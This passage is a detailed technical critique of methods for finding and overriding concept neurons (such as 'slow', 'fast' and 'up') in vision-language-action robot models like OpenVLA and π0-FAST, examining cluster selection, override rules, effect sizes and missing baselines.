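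By the same calculation, 21 of the 24 neurons in the four clusters are in layers 15 to 17. This may be because those layers contain more word-like neurons. But vocabulary projection is also more reliable near the output, so a search by words would find mostly late neurons even if early ones encoded the same concepts. None of the 24 is in layer 18, the last layer, possibly because robot training devoted more of it to action tokens.

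The "slow" and "fast" clusters therefore differ in depth as well as in meaning. All six "fast" neurons are in layers 15 to 17, while two of the "slow" ones are in layers 5 and 7. The 13 layers after layer 5 and the 11 after layer 7 can still transform what these two neurons add to the residual stream.

For their simulation, Häon and colleagues hand-picked "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 neurons each in OpenVLA, choosing neurons whose top tokens expressed large or small motion. The paper doesn't list the neurons in these clusters, so readers can't check them as they can for π0-FAST using the table.

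### Nearest neighbours of a neuron

Häon and colleagues used a more automatic procedure to find "up" neurons in OpenVLA:

1. Project each value vector and keep its five highest-scoring tokens.
2. Average the output vectors of these five tokens, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The result is the neuron's semantic embedding.
3. Group each neuron with the $k$ neurons whose semantic embeddings are most similar to its own, with $k$ set to 10, 20 or 40.
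4. Average the semantic embeddings in each group to get the group's centroid.
5. Look up the output vector of the word "up" and take the group whose centroid is most similar to it.

In symbols, the semantic embedding of neuron $i$ is

$$e_i = \sum_{j \in T_i} p_{ij}\, w_j ,$$

where $T_i$ is the set of its top five tokens, $w_j$ is the output vector of token $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the token's share after softmax. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

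$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so the result is the same whether the softmax covers the whole vocabulary or only the five tokens.

In the invented example from the previous section, the neuron with value vector (2, 1) promoted "slow", "calm" and a short-step action token, with shares of 50%, 30% and 18%. With three tokens instead of five, its semantic embedding is

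$$0.50\,(1.5,\, 0) + 0.30\,(1,\, 0.5) + 0.18\,(0.5,\, 1) = (1.14,\, 0.33).$$

Its cosine with the output vector of "slow" is 0.96. Now call this neuron B and add three others with the semantic embeddings A = (1, 0), C = (0.87, 0.50) and D = (−0.17, 0.98). The cosines between them are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.96 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.34 |
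| D | −0.17 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 1 |

Suppose that each neuron forms a group with its single nearest neighbour. A's nearest neighbour is B, D's is C, and B and C are each other's nearest neighbours. This gives three different groups, {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}. Their centroids have cosines of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.43 with "slow", so the procedure selects A and B.

Finding neighbours is not clustering in the strict sense, although Häon and colleagues call it k-nearest-neighbour clustering. A clustering method such as k-means puts every neuron in exactly one group. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With two centres, it would put A, B and C in one group and leave D alone. The $k$ stands for the number of groups in k-means and the number of neighbours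 in a nearest-neighbour search.

Neighbour groups can overlap, since B belongs to more than one, and the paper doesn't explain how these groups became clusters. In the simplest reading, every neuron seeds its own group, which would give OpenVLA 352,256 overlapping candidates. Dividing the neurons into separate groups of ten would instead give about 35,000. The published "up" cluster for $k = 10$ has ten members, which fits the simplest reading if each neuron counts as a member of its own group.

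The search also always finds $k$ neighbours, however distant they are. D is paired with C even though their cosine is only 0.34, and a search with $k = 40$ returns 40 "up" neurons whether OpenVLA has 12 good ones or 400. An experiment that compares clusters of 10, 20 and 40 neurons therefore varies more than size, because the larger clusters probably also contain weaker matches. Setting a minimum cosine and letting the cluster size vary would keep the match quality more constant.

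This is the "up" cluster for $k = 10$, drawn from all of OpenVLA's layers:

| Neuron | Layer | Top-five tokens other than spellings of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| 153784 | 14 | the action token for 0.428, oks, cker |
| 225616 | 21 | left |
| 263055 | 24 | pto |
| 263704 | 24 | Down |
| 274043 | 25 | none |
| 276423 | 26 | coming, forth |
| 285310 | 26 | none |
| 287383 | 27 | none |
| 287766 | 27 | none |
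| 323343 | 30 | none |

These lists are cleaner than those of the "slow" cluster, and half of them contain only "up" in various spellings. "Up" is a convenient concept because it is a short, common word with several entries in Llama's vocabulary. A word that the tokenizer splits into pieces has no output vector of its own, and the paper doesn't explain how to combine the vectors of the pieces.

However, the token "up" has the same output vector whether it refers to upward movement or is part of "sign up", "give up" or "upcoming". Neuron 276423 promotes "coming" and "forth" alongside "up", which suggests "upcoming" and "forthcoming" rather than upward movement. The procedure does not distinguish between these senses.

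The semantic embedding also leaves out most of the value vector. Neurons 274043, 285310, 287383 and 287766 have the same printed top-five list, so their semantic embeddings are probably almost identical. But the scores of five closely related tokens barely constrain a direction in 4,096 dimensions, so the four value vectors could differ greatly in what else they promote. Holding the neurons at a fixed activation adds their full value vectors to the residual stream, including everything the semantic embeddings leave out.

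To compare early and late layers, Häon and colleagues ran the search separately on the first 16 layers and the last 16. Nine of the ten neurons in the table's full-model cluster are in the last 16 layers, so that cluster and the late cluster probably share many members. This also suggests that the early cluster matches "up" less well. If so, a difference in effect between early and late steering could be due to how well the clusters match the concept as well as to their depth.

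### Nearest neighbours of a word

A simpler way to find "up" neurons is to compare each one directly with the word. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this in a steering method they call CTRL-STEER, also using OpenVLA:

1. Keep each neuron's 20 highest-scoring tokens and average their embeddings, weighted by probability.
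2. Choose words that express the concept. For motion, these are "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward".
3. For each word, find the five neurons whose semantic embeddings have the highest cosine with the word's embedding.
4. Merge the six sets, which gives at most 30 neurons.
5. Read the top tokens of each candidate and remove neurons that promote unrelated or conflicting concepts.
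6. Keep the ten neurons with the strongest and most consistent match.

This avoids the question of overlapping groups and guarantees that every candidate is close to one of the words. Using a centroid doesn't guarantee this, because a centroid can be closer to a word than any of its neurons are. If two neurons point 40 degrees to either side of "up", their average has a cosine of 1 with "up", but each neuron has a cosine of only 0.77.

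Using 20 tokens instead of five makes the embedding depend less on one or two odd fragments, but it also reduces the main word's influence if only the first few listed tokens are related. Babu and colleagues don't compare the two settings, so it's hard to tell which effect matters more.

The filtering in step 5 is strict enough that it might well have removed the OpenVLA neuron that promotes both "Up" and "Down", and the π0-FAST neurons that promote both "low" and "high". But it depends on personal judgement and removes up to 20 of the 30 candidates, so two people could easily end up with different sets. The paper doesn't list the ten neurons that were kept, and says only that most were in the second half of the network. It does give the partly manual selection as one of the method's limitations.

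CTRL-STEER also produces a different kind of set, covering motion in all six directions instead of one concept such as "up". Babu and colleagues use motion neurons to control the height and speed of the arm, although none of the six direction words refers to speed. One of their two controllers applies the same strength to all ten neurons, which strengthens any "up" and "down" neurons together. The other gives each neuron its own strength, so it can learn to favour some directions over others.

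Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, use a looser rule for models that guide a robot through a building. They select every neuron that has at least one concept word among its top 20 tokens:

$$S_\ell(c) = \{\, i : T_i^{20} \cap T(c) \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

Here $T_i^{20}$ contains the top 20 tokens of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $T(c)$ is the set of words for concept $c$. The number of neurons in a concept's group depends on how many match, so "forward" need not have exactly ten. However, a single match is weak evidence, since the neuron's other 19 tokens may be unrelated to the concept. DualVLN, the model being steered, has 18,944 neurons per layer and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. If the top-20 lists were random, each token would still appear in two or three lists per layer on average.

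Makowski and colleagues also select a second set of neurons for the opposite concept, such as "left" when they want the robot to turn right. They hold the first set at a positive value and the second at a negative one, which reverses the second set's effect. Häon and colleagues only raised the activations of neurons for the concept they wanted.

Makowski and colleagues used the same top-20 lists to count direction words before and after navigation training. DualVLN builds on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and expresses movements as arrow symbols instead of words. Neurons that promote "forward", "left" and "right" remained after training, and more neurons promoted arrows, especially in the last layers. This agrees with what Häon and colleagues found in π0-FAST.

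### Labels for every neuron

A researcher can also label a whole layer at once and then take all the neurons with a given label. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* did this in π0.5 by projecting PaliGemma's value vectors onto a set of words related to robot tasks. The paper numbers the 18 layers from 0 to 17 and gives these counts for the first and the last:

| Category | Layer 0 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
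| Motion verbs (pick, place, move, push, pull) | 4,231 (25.8%) | 6,606 (40.3%) |
| Gripper state | 998 (6.1%) | 2,989 (18.2%) |
| Objects | 3,660 (22.3%) | 2,907 (17.7%) |
| Direction | not reported | 2,223 (13.6%) |
| Spatial relations | 1,655 (10.1%) | 1,151 (7.0%) |

The paper concludes that processing in the model shifts from perception towards action. But its figures for layer 17 add up to 15,876 neurons, or 96.9% of the layer, leaving only 508 unlabelled. It is hard to believe that nearly every neuron in a model trained largely on internet text and images represents picking, placing or gripping. For example, none of the five categories fits the last-layer neuron for given names that Häon and colleagues found in π0-FAST.

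The likely explanation is that every neuron has to get a label. The paper doesn't state its rule for assigning labels, but if each neuron gets the category whose words score highest, even a random direction would get a label, however low its score. The shares would then depend partly on how many words each category has. With a hypothetical list of 50 words, 20 of them motion verbs, random directions would be labelled as motion verbs about 40% of the time. Labelling random vectors in the same way would show how much of the 40.3% comes from the word list.

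The changes between layers are better evidence than the totals, provided that the same words and rule apply to both layers. A long list of motion verbs would raise the share in layer 0 as well as in layer 17, so it can't by itself explain the rise from 25.8% to 40.3% or the tripling of gripper neurons. But the reliability of projection also changes with depth, which could explain some of the shift.

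The 6,606 "motion verb" neurons are also useless for steering π0.5 because they are in the last feedforward layer, which comes too late to affect the action expert.

The same paper labelled the neurons of OpenVLA-OFT with 80 finer concepts. In the last layer, 7,245 neurons have the label for "in" and 6,727 have the label for "on". The layer has 11,008 neurons, so at least 2,964 have both labels. This procedure therefore allows more than one label per neuron, whereas the π0.5 counts are consistent with one label per neuron.

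The paper takes these numbers as a sign that spatial relations dominate at every depth. But "in" and "on" are among the most common words in English, and most of their uses don't describe the position of an object. A label that applies to two thirds of a layer also barely narrows the choice of neurons. The label for the object "can", which covers 1,175 neurons in the last layer, has a similar problem with other meanings if it depends on matching the token, since "can" is much more often a verb.

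These labels are more useful for comparing layers or models than for steering. Häon and colleagues needed six neurons for a cluster, so anyone steering with a category of 6,606 neurons would first have to narrow it down using some measure of how well each neuron fits.

### Neurons that are active together

All the procedures above group neurons by what they write into the residual stream. Another approach groups neurons that respond to the same inputs. It uses the input weights, which determine a neuron's activation, and needs recordings of the model as it runs.

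*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) does this in language models with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. The method begins with a table $A$ of activations from one feedforward layer, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is as close to $A$ as possible:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

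Each column of $Z$ is a group of neurons, with a weight for every neuron that can be positive or negative. Each row of $Y$ gives one group's strength on each input, and these strengths cannot be negative. To minimise the total squared difference between $A$ and $ZY$, the algorithm alternates between solving exactly for the best $Z$ given the current $Y$ and improving $Y$ with a rule that keeps it nonnegative.

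Take three neurons and four inputs, and suppose that the robot moves slowly in the first two inputs and to the left in the last two:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 & -3 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first group consists of neurons 1 and 2, with weights 2 and 1, and is active only in the slow inputs. The second consists of neuron 3 and neuron 2 with its sign reversed, and is active only when the robot moves left. Neuron 2 therefore belongs to both groups, with opposite signs. A keyword count would put it in a group or leave it out, but would not show that its activation can be negative.

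Each group also defines a direction in the residual stream, which is the weighted sum of its neurons' value vectors. For the first group, this is $2v_1 + v_2$. A researcher could steer with this direction as with a concept cluster, except that the data would set the neurons' relative activations, whereas Häon and colleagues give every neuron in a cluster the same activation.

The gated neurons in Llama 2 and PaliGemma need negative weights. Classical nonnegative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* considers it unsuitable for neural network activations unless they are preprocessed, which may distort them. The same review notes that the semi-nonnegative version gave features competitive with those of sparse autoencoders in small tests, but systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

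The factorisation finds groups without naming them. To learn that the first group is about slowness, a researcher has to look at the inputs on which it is strongest or project its direction onto the vocabulary. The factorisation might also find groups that no one would think to search for, such as neurons that are active just before the gripper touches an object.

A contrastive method searches activations for a concept chosen in advance. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* applies contrastive identification to feedforward neurons in SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters. The paper gives a contrastive scoring formula for sparse autoencoder features. A feature's score is the product of two numbers. The first is the difference in the feature's average activation between tasks with and without the concept, divided by the standard deviation. The second is the fraction of samples in which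 the feature is among the most active.

The procedures differ in what they need besides the model's weights, and not all of them have reached robot policies:

| Procedure | What it needs besides the weights | Robot policies |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword count (Häon and colleagues) | one or two keywords | π0-FAST |
| Neighbours of each neuron (Häon and colleagues) | a concept word | OpenVLA |
| Neighbours of six words (Babu and colleagues) | the words and a person to filter the results | OpenVLA, X-VLA |
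| One match in 20 tokens (Makowski and colleagues) | a set of concept words | DualVLN |
| Category labels (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*) | words for each category | π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT |
| Contrast between tasks (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*) | activations from tasks with and without the concept | SmolVLA |
| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | activations from varied inputs | apparently none |

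The closest equivalent in a VLA to the method in the last row groups moments instead of neurons. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) clusters the internal states of the action decoder, which produces the robot's commands. It criticises the clustering by Häon and colleagues for not examining the decoder. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that clustering decoder states in GR00T N1.5, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, showed patterns of position, time and movement becoming distinct in the middle layers. Such clusters show when the policy is in a similar state, but they don't identify a set of neurons to switch on.

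The amount of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle to factorising a VLA's neurons. Every command the robot issues involves hundreds of token positions, and activations from 10,000 positions in one OpenVLA layer take up about 220 megabytes at two bytes per number. Varied data is harder to get, as Häon and colleagues point out for sparse autoencoders. Their 120 recordings of a toy being moved at three speeds would be a reasonable place to start.

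Those recordings could also test the word-based clusters. If the six "slow" neurons tend to be active together when the arm moves slowly, the words and the activations support the same grouping. If they are rarely active together, holding all six at a high value puts the network in a state it seldom reaches on its own.

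## Setting a cluster's activations while the robot runs

Häon and colleagues use static steering, which holds every neuron in a cluster at the same value, the steering strength α, throughout a run.

### The override rule

If $S$ is the cluster, the rule for each neuron's activation is

$$\tilde a_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S, \\ a_i(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The feedforward layer then adds up its value vectors as usual. Subtracting its ordinary output from this new output leaves only the neurons in the cluster:

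$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - a_i(x)\big)\, v_i .$$

The layer adds this extra vector Δ to the residual stream. Babu and colleagues point out that Δ is a weighted sum of the chosen value vectors, whatever the value of α.

Suppose α is 10. A neuron whose activation would have been 0.3 then adds an extra 9.7 times its value vector, and one whose activation would have been −2 adds an extra 12 times. But if the activation would have been 14, the override subtracts 4 times the value vector, so it weakens the most strongly active neurons. Häon and colleagues write that they "upweight" vectors by a coefficient of 10, which sounds like multiplication, but their equation replaces the activation. Multiplying would leave an inactive neuron inactive and make a negative activation more negative.

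The rule does not specify token positions, so as written it applies everywhere the layer runs, including every image patch, every word of the instruction and every action token already emitted. The "slow" direction therefore affects the model's representation of the table and the cup as well as the position where the model chooses a command.

The override adds little computing time. On ten LIBERO tasks, Babu and colleagues measured 0.187 seconds per step for unsteered OpenVLA and 0.196 to 0.197 seconds with static steering, about 5% more. Peak memory did not increase.

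Makowski and colleagues also steer the neurons for the opposite concept, holding the desired set at 10 and the opposite set at −10. Anything the two sets share, such as a general association with turning, then tends to cancel out. Over five episodes, favouring "left" over "right" increased left-turn commands by 7.8% and reduced right-turn commands by 3.0%. Favouring "forward" over turning increased forward commands by 3.2% and reduced left turns by 19.3%, but right turns by only 0.8%. Five episodes are too few to tell whether the difference between left and right turns is real.

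### From the residual stream to the robot's command

The effect of Δ depends on the length of the vector it is added to. According to *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Llama 2 models apply RMSNorm before every attention layer, every feedforward layer and the final output matrix. RMSNorm rescales the stream to a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The later layers therefore respond to the stream's direction rather than its length.

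Suppose the stream is 100 units long and Δ is 24.5 units long and at right angles to it. Adding Δ turns the stream by about 14 degrees, and rescaling then shrinks everything else the stream represents by about 3%. If Δ were also 100 units long, the stream would turn by 45 degrees and the rest would shrink by 29%. A very strong override therefore adds "slow" but weakens the information the robot needs to find the cup.

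Δ then affects the command in two ways. It changes the inputs to later layers, where attention copies parts of the altered stream between positions and the activations of feedforward neurons change too. It also reaches the output matrix directly, changing the score of token $j$ by about $w_j \cdot \Delta$, ignoring the final rescaling.

Behaviour can change abruptly as α increases, even though the scores change smoothly. In an invented example that includes only the direct route, the model gives a short-step action token 20%, a long-step token 60%, and all other tokens together 20%. Δ raises the short step's score by 2 and lowers the long step's by 0.5. After softmax, the short step has 72% and the long step 18%. With half as much steering, the figures are 45% and 39%, and with a quarter as much, 31% and 50%. If the software always takes the most probable token, the command is still the long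 step at quarter strength but switches to the short step at half and full strength.

In OpenVLA, the direct route also affects all seven numbers in a command, because they share the same action tokens. For an "up" cluster to raise the arm without also moving it sideways, later layers have to make its effect specific to the vertical coordinate, which can't happen for a neuron in the last layer.

A strong enough override might also make the model output a word instead of a valid command. The neurons in an "up" cluster promote the word "up" more than most action tokens, so the override could make the word score higher than every action token. Häon and colleagues don't report whether this happened in their experiments or how their software would handle it.

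### Overriding the activation or only its gate

A gated layer has three weight matrices. The gate projection computes $k_i \cdot x$, the up-projection (unrelated to the concept "up") computes $u_i \cdot x$, and the down-projection contains the value vectors. A neuron's activation is the product $g(k_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$, and researchers can intervene before or after the multiplication.

Häon and colleagues mainly intervene after the multiplication, overwriting the activations that enter the down-projection. In OpenVLA they use a hook, which is code that runs whenever the program reaches a chosen part of the network. For π0-FAST they rewrote the feedforward layer to take the neuron indices and α as inputs. Both versions fix the whole activation at α, whatever the camera shows.

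In OpenVLA they also tried placing the hook on the gate projection. This fixes $k_i \cdot x$ at α but leaves the second factor alone, so the activation becomes $g(\alpha)\,(u_i \cdot x)$. The results can be very different, as these hypothetical values for α = 10 show:

| Second factor, $u_i \cdot x$ | Activation with the down-projection override | Activation with the gate override |
|---|---|---|
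| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 10 | −5 |

The gate override holds the gate open and lets the input decide how far the neuron pushes, and in which direction.

Häon and colleagues found that the two overrides performed similarly in exploratory experiments, but they give no figures. Similar performance would make sense if the second factor is usually positive for the neurons they chose. If it is often negative, the similarity is harder to reconcile with the idea that the direction of the push determines the behaviour. Recording $u_i \cdot x$ over a few runs would show how often it is negative.

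Their formula for the gate override uses GELU, but OpenVLA's gate uses Swish. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on OpenVLA's language model, confirms this.

The mistake doesn't affect the down-projection override, which discards the value of $g$. For the gate override, the real network would compute Swish(α) instead of GELU(α). At α = 2 this gives 1.76 instead of 1.95, and at α = 4 it gives 3.93 instead of 4.00. At α = 10 the two differ by less than 0.001, so the error is negligible at most of the strengths Häon and colleagues used.

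### Strength, cluster size and agreement

Two clusters of the same size, held at the same strength, can push the stream by very different amounts. Suppose that a cluster has $n$ value vectors, each of length 1, and that every pair has the same cosine $c$. The squared length of their sum is the total of all their dot products with themselves and each other. The $n$ products of a vector with itself are each 1, and the $n(n-1)$ products of different vectors are each $c$. If the natural activations are small enough to ignore, the length of the push is

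$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \alpha \sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,c}.$$

For α = 10 this gives:

| Neurons in the cluster | Unrelated vectors ($c = 0$) | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.5$ | Identical vectors ($c = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.5 | 30.0 | 45.8 | 60 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 43.6 | 74.2 | 100 |
| 20 | 44.7 | 76.2 | 144.9 | 200 |
| 40 | 63.2 | 140.0 | 286.4 | 400 |

Doubling α doubles the push, but the effect of doubling the number of neurons depends on how closely their vectors align. It multiplies the push by about 1.4 if the vectors are unrelated and almost doubles it at $c = 0.5$. Even a cosine of 0.1 makes the push of a 40-neuron cluster more than twice what it would be with unrelated vectors.

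This creates a problem for comparisons with random neurons. On the real robot, Häon and colleagues compared their themed clusters with a random set of six neurons, also held at 10. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are likely to be nearly at right angles, which gives a push of about 24.5. The vectors of neurons that promote the same words probably point in more similar directions, and at $c = 0.5$ they would give a push of 45.8. The random set therefore pushes less, regardless of what its neurons mean. It would have to be held at 18.7 to match the themed cluster in this example.

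The paper doesn't give the actual cosines, but anyone with the model's weights could calculate them. The neurons in the "slow" cluster may have lower cosines with one another than those in a cluster built on one word, since three promote "slow" and three promote "safe". If the cosines were 0.5 within each group of three and 0 between the groups, the push would be 34.6.

Agreement affects the direction of the push as well as its length. Suppose each of six neurons has a cosine of 0.5 with the "slow" direction, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between any two neurons is then 0.25, and at α = 10 the total push is 36.7 units long, with 30 units towards "slow". The cluster's push therefore has a cosine of 0.82 with "slow", compared with 0.5 for a single neuron.

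These calculations assume that the value vectors are equally long, but real ones may differ, and a single long vector could dominate a cluster. They also assume that all the neurons are in the same layer, but the "slow" cluster has neurons in layers 5, 7 and 15 (if Häon and colleagues number neurons layer by layer). By the time the model adds the layer-15 vectors, the intervening layers have transformed the earlier ones, so the lengths no longer combine according to the formula. If some neurons in the cluster already have activations of around 8, setting them to 10 raises each by only about 2.

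For the same reasons, a strength of 10 isn't equivalent in π0-FAST and OpenVLA. Babu and colleagues cap the strength at 20 when they adjust it by feedback, because they found that stronger interventions harmed task performance. That limit applies to their ten neurons in OpenVLA, and a cluster with longer or more similar value vectors might harm performance at a much lower strength.

### Early, late and all layers

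Häon and colleagues also tested whether it matters which layers contain the neurons being set. They used OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, with "up" clusters from the first 16 layers, the last 16, or all 32. In the all-layer condition, the search could select neurons from any layer but didn't have to include some from each.

Häon and colleagues tried clusters of 10, 20 and 40 neurons at six strengths, presumably the same 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 20 as in their experiment with "fast" and "slow" clusters. Three depths, three sizes and six strengths make 54 configurations. On their project page, they mention 78 ablations in total, which fits these 54 plus 24 for the "fast" and "slow" clusters.

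The outcome was the mean displacement of the end-effector along the Y axis:

| Source of the "up" neurons | Mean Y-displacement |
|---|---|
| Early layers | 0.007 |
| Late layers | 0.086 |
| All layers | 0.098 |

Häon and colleagues also give effect sizes, $d$, normally the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. It was −0.376 for early against late, −0.321 for early against all layers, and −0.062 for late against all layers. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

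The averages make the contrast look larger than it was. Dividing each difference by its effect size gives standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, at least twice the largest average in the table. If the results were normally distributed, a randomly chosen result from the late condition would exceed one from the early condition only about 60% of the time. Some of the spread probably comes from averaging over all sizes and strengths, which mixes very weak interventions with very strong ones.

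It is also unclear whether the arm went up, because Häon and colleagues don't define the Y axis. LIBERO runs on the MuJoCo physics engine, where gravity acts along the Z axis by default. If the experiment used the simulator's own coordinates, Y was horizontal, and the figures show that the "up" cluster moved the arm sideways. Some other software uses Y for height, so Häon and colleagues may have relabelled the axes. Until someone checks their code, the experiment is evidence that the source of the neurons affects the robot's motion, but not that "up" neurons raise the arm.

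Even if Y is vertical, the averages need to be compared with those from unsteered runs, because picking up a mug and putting it in a microwave moves the arm along every axis even without steering. An average of 0.007 for the early clusters could mean that they had almost no effect or cancelled some of the arm's usual movement. Häon and colleagues give neither the unsteered average nor the unit. If the unit is metres, 0.098 is about 10 centimetres.

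The late and all-layer conditions differ only slightly, probably because their clusters share many neurons. On the project page, Häon and colleagues write that clusters with neurons from all layers "consistently produce stronger motion effects", but an effect size of 0.062 is too small to support this. They are more careful in the paper, where they add that late clusters can match all-layer ones at higher strengths and larger sizes.

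The gap between early and late clusters is larger, and Häon and colleagues consider it consistent with the model concentrating explicit motion concepts in its final stages. But the early cluster probably also matched "up" less well. Its value vectors may have been shorter or pointed in less similar directions, which would have weakened its push at the same α. An early push also passes through many more layers before reaching the action tokens, and those layers may change it or partly undo it.

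A cleaner test would sum the value vectors of the late "up" cluster and add that same vector after layer 8, 16, 24 or 31, scaled each time to the same fraction of the stream's length. Any difference in height from the unsteered runs would then depend on the layer, not on which neurons the search found there. But the direction for "up" may differ between layers, so a weak result at layer 8 would not prove that the model has no concept of "up" there.

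## Experiments with slow, fast, low and high clusters

Häon and colleagues tested pairs of opposite clusters in three experiments. In simulation, they compared "fast" with "slow" in OpenVLA. On the real UR5 arm, they compared "low" with "high" and "slow" with "fast" in π0-FAST. The "low" and "slow" clusters changed the output of π0-FAST, while "high" and "fast" made little difference.

### "Fast" against "slow" in simulation

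A version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long controlled the simulated arm in the suite's ten tasks. For each of two concepts, "fast" and "slow", Häon and colleagues hand-picked a cluster of 10 neurons and one of 20, and held them at strengths of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 20. They ran each of the 24 configurations ten times per task, for a total of 2,400 runs. They fixed the random seeds, so a "fast" run and a "slow" run could start from the same scene.

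The experiments measured the displacement of the end-effector. The paper doesn't define this measure, but the project page calls it "step-wise", so it is probably the distance moved per step, which is a measure of speed. Displacement was on average 27.73% larger with "fast" clusters than with "slow" ones, and at most 148.54% larger. The paper reports 10 matched comparisons, all with p < 0.001 in a paired t-test, and effect sizes $d$ from −0.091 to 1.419.

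The average depends heavily on the extreme case, 148.54%. If that case is one of the ten comparisons averaged, the other nine average about 14%.

The negative effect size means that the arm moved further with the "slow" cluster in at least one comparison, despite the paper's claim that "fast" clusters "consistently" gave larger displacements. If all ten differences are significant, at least one of them is significant in the opposite direction to that claim.

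It is also hard to see how such a small effect could be significant. A paired t-test takes the difference within each matched pair and compares the average difference with its spread. If $d$ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, then for $n$ pairs

$$t = d\sqrt{n}.$$

With 100 pairs, an effect of −0.091 gives a $t$ of −0.91 and a p of about 0.4. Reaching p < 0.001 would take about 1,300 pairs, more than the 1,200 pairs of runs in the whole experiment. The paper doesn't state the unit of pairing, so the test may have paired individual steps instead of runs. That would give many thousands of pairs, but successive steps of one run are not independent, so the p-values would be far too small. Alternatively, $d$ could use the ordinary spread between runs, and the matched runs could be almost identical. With 100 pairs, this would require a correlation of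 about 0.96 between matched runs.

It also doesn't explain why there are ten comparisons. With two sizes and six strengths, "fast" and "slow" could be compared at 12 settings. There might be one comparison per task, with all settings pooled, in which case the negative result would be for one task. Or Häon and colleagues might have left out one of the six strengths, leaving ten settings, in which case the negative result would be for one combination of size and strength.

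### The missing unsteered runs

A comparison between "fast" and "slow" doesn't show which cluster had the effect. All three of these invented results give a difference of about 28%:

| Displacement per step | Unsteered | "Slow" cluster | "Fast" cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "slow" works | 10 mm | 7.8 mm | 10 mm |
| Only "fast" works | 10 mm | 10 mm | 12.8 mm |
| Both slow the arm | 10 mm | 5.5 mm | 7.0 mm |

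Häon and colleagues write that the fixed seeds allow precise comparisons between baseline and intervention trajectories, so they may have recorded unsteered runs. But the text gives no displacement for unsteered runs, and the results figure's caption mentions only "fast" and "slow" interventions.

Babu and colleagues provide part of the missing baseline. They measured the average end-effector speed of OpenVLA with and without static steering, apparently using their ten neurons for direction words such as "up" and "left". The speeds are in centimetres per second:

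| LIBERO suite | Unsteered | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| Goal | 14.0 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| Object | 14.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 10.2 |
| Spatial | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 |

At strengths of 5 and 10, the average speed stays within about 7% of the unsteered value. At 20, it rises by 13% in LIBERO-Long but falls by 28% in LIBERO-Object and 32% in LIBERO-Spatial. A strong enough override of neurons chosen for direction can therefore change the speed by as much as the average gap between "fast" and "slow". (It also ruins most runs at that strength.)

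Average speed can be a misleading measure of how the arm moves. In LIBERO-Spatial, the strongest override lowered the average speed by a third, but the amount by which the arm exceeded 20 cm/s in its fastest stretches rose from 3.6 to 6.2 cm/s. The arm probably alternated between standing still and jerking. Babu and colleagues also consider average speed unreliable because the arm is almost stationary while it grasps an object.

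Standing still is a known failure of OpenVLA. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's internal state at one layer with an imperfect reconstruction. Failed runs typically collapsed to near-zero actions and stayed there. Once the arm stops, the camera image stops changing, so the policy keeps choosing the same near-zero action. A "slow" cluster could therefore produce very small displacements just by disturbing the network. Häon and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that a cluster can conflate "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and the simulation results don't separate the two.

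If paired runs differed only in which cluster was active, the experiment shows that the choice of cluster affects how far the arm moves. It doesn't show that "fast" neurons speed the arm up. Without random clusters for comparison, it also can't show that the neurons' meanings cause the difference, because one cluster might have a larger effect on the network than the other at the same strength.

### Two pick-and-place tasks on the UR5

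The robot experiments have the baselines that the simulation lacks. They also required new training, because π0-FAST had never seen this robot and could not perform tasks on it. Häon and colleagues recorded their own demonstrations, moving the arm with a joystick, and deliberately varied the property they wanted to steer:

| | Height task | Speed task |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot does | puts a toy penguin in a basket | puts a toy seal on a plate |
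| Demonstrations | 75: 25 each at low, medium and high height | 120: 40 each at slow, medium and fast speed, half per plate |
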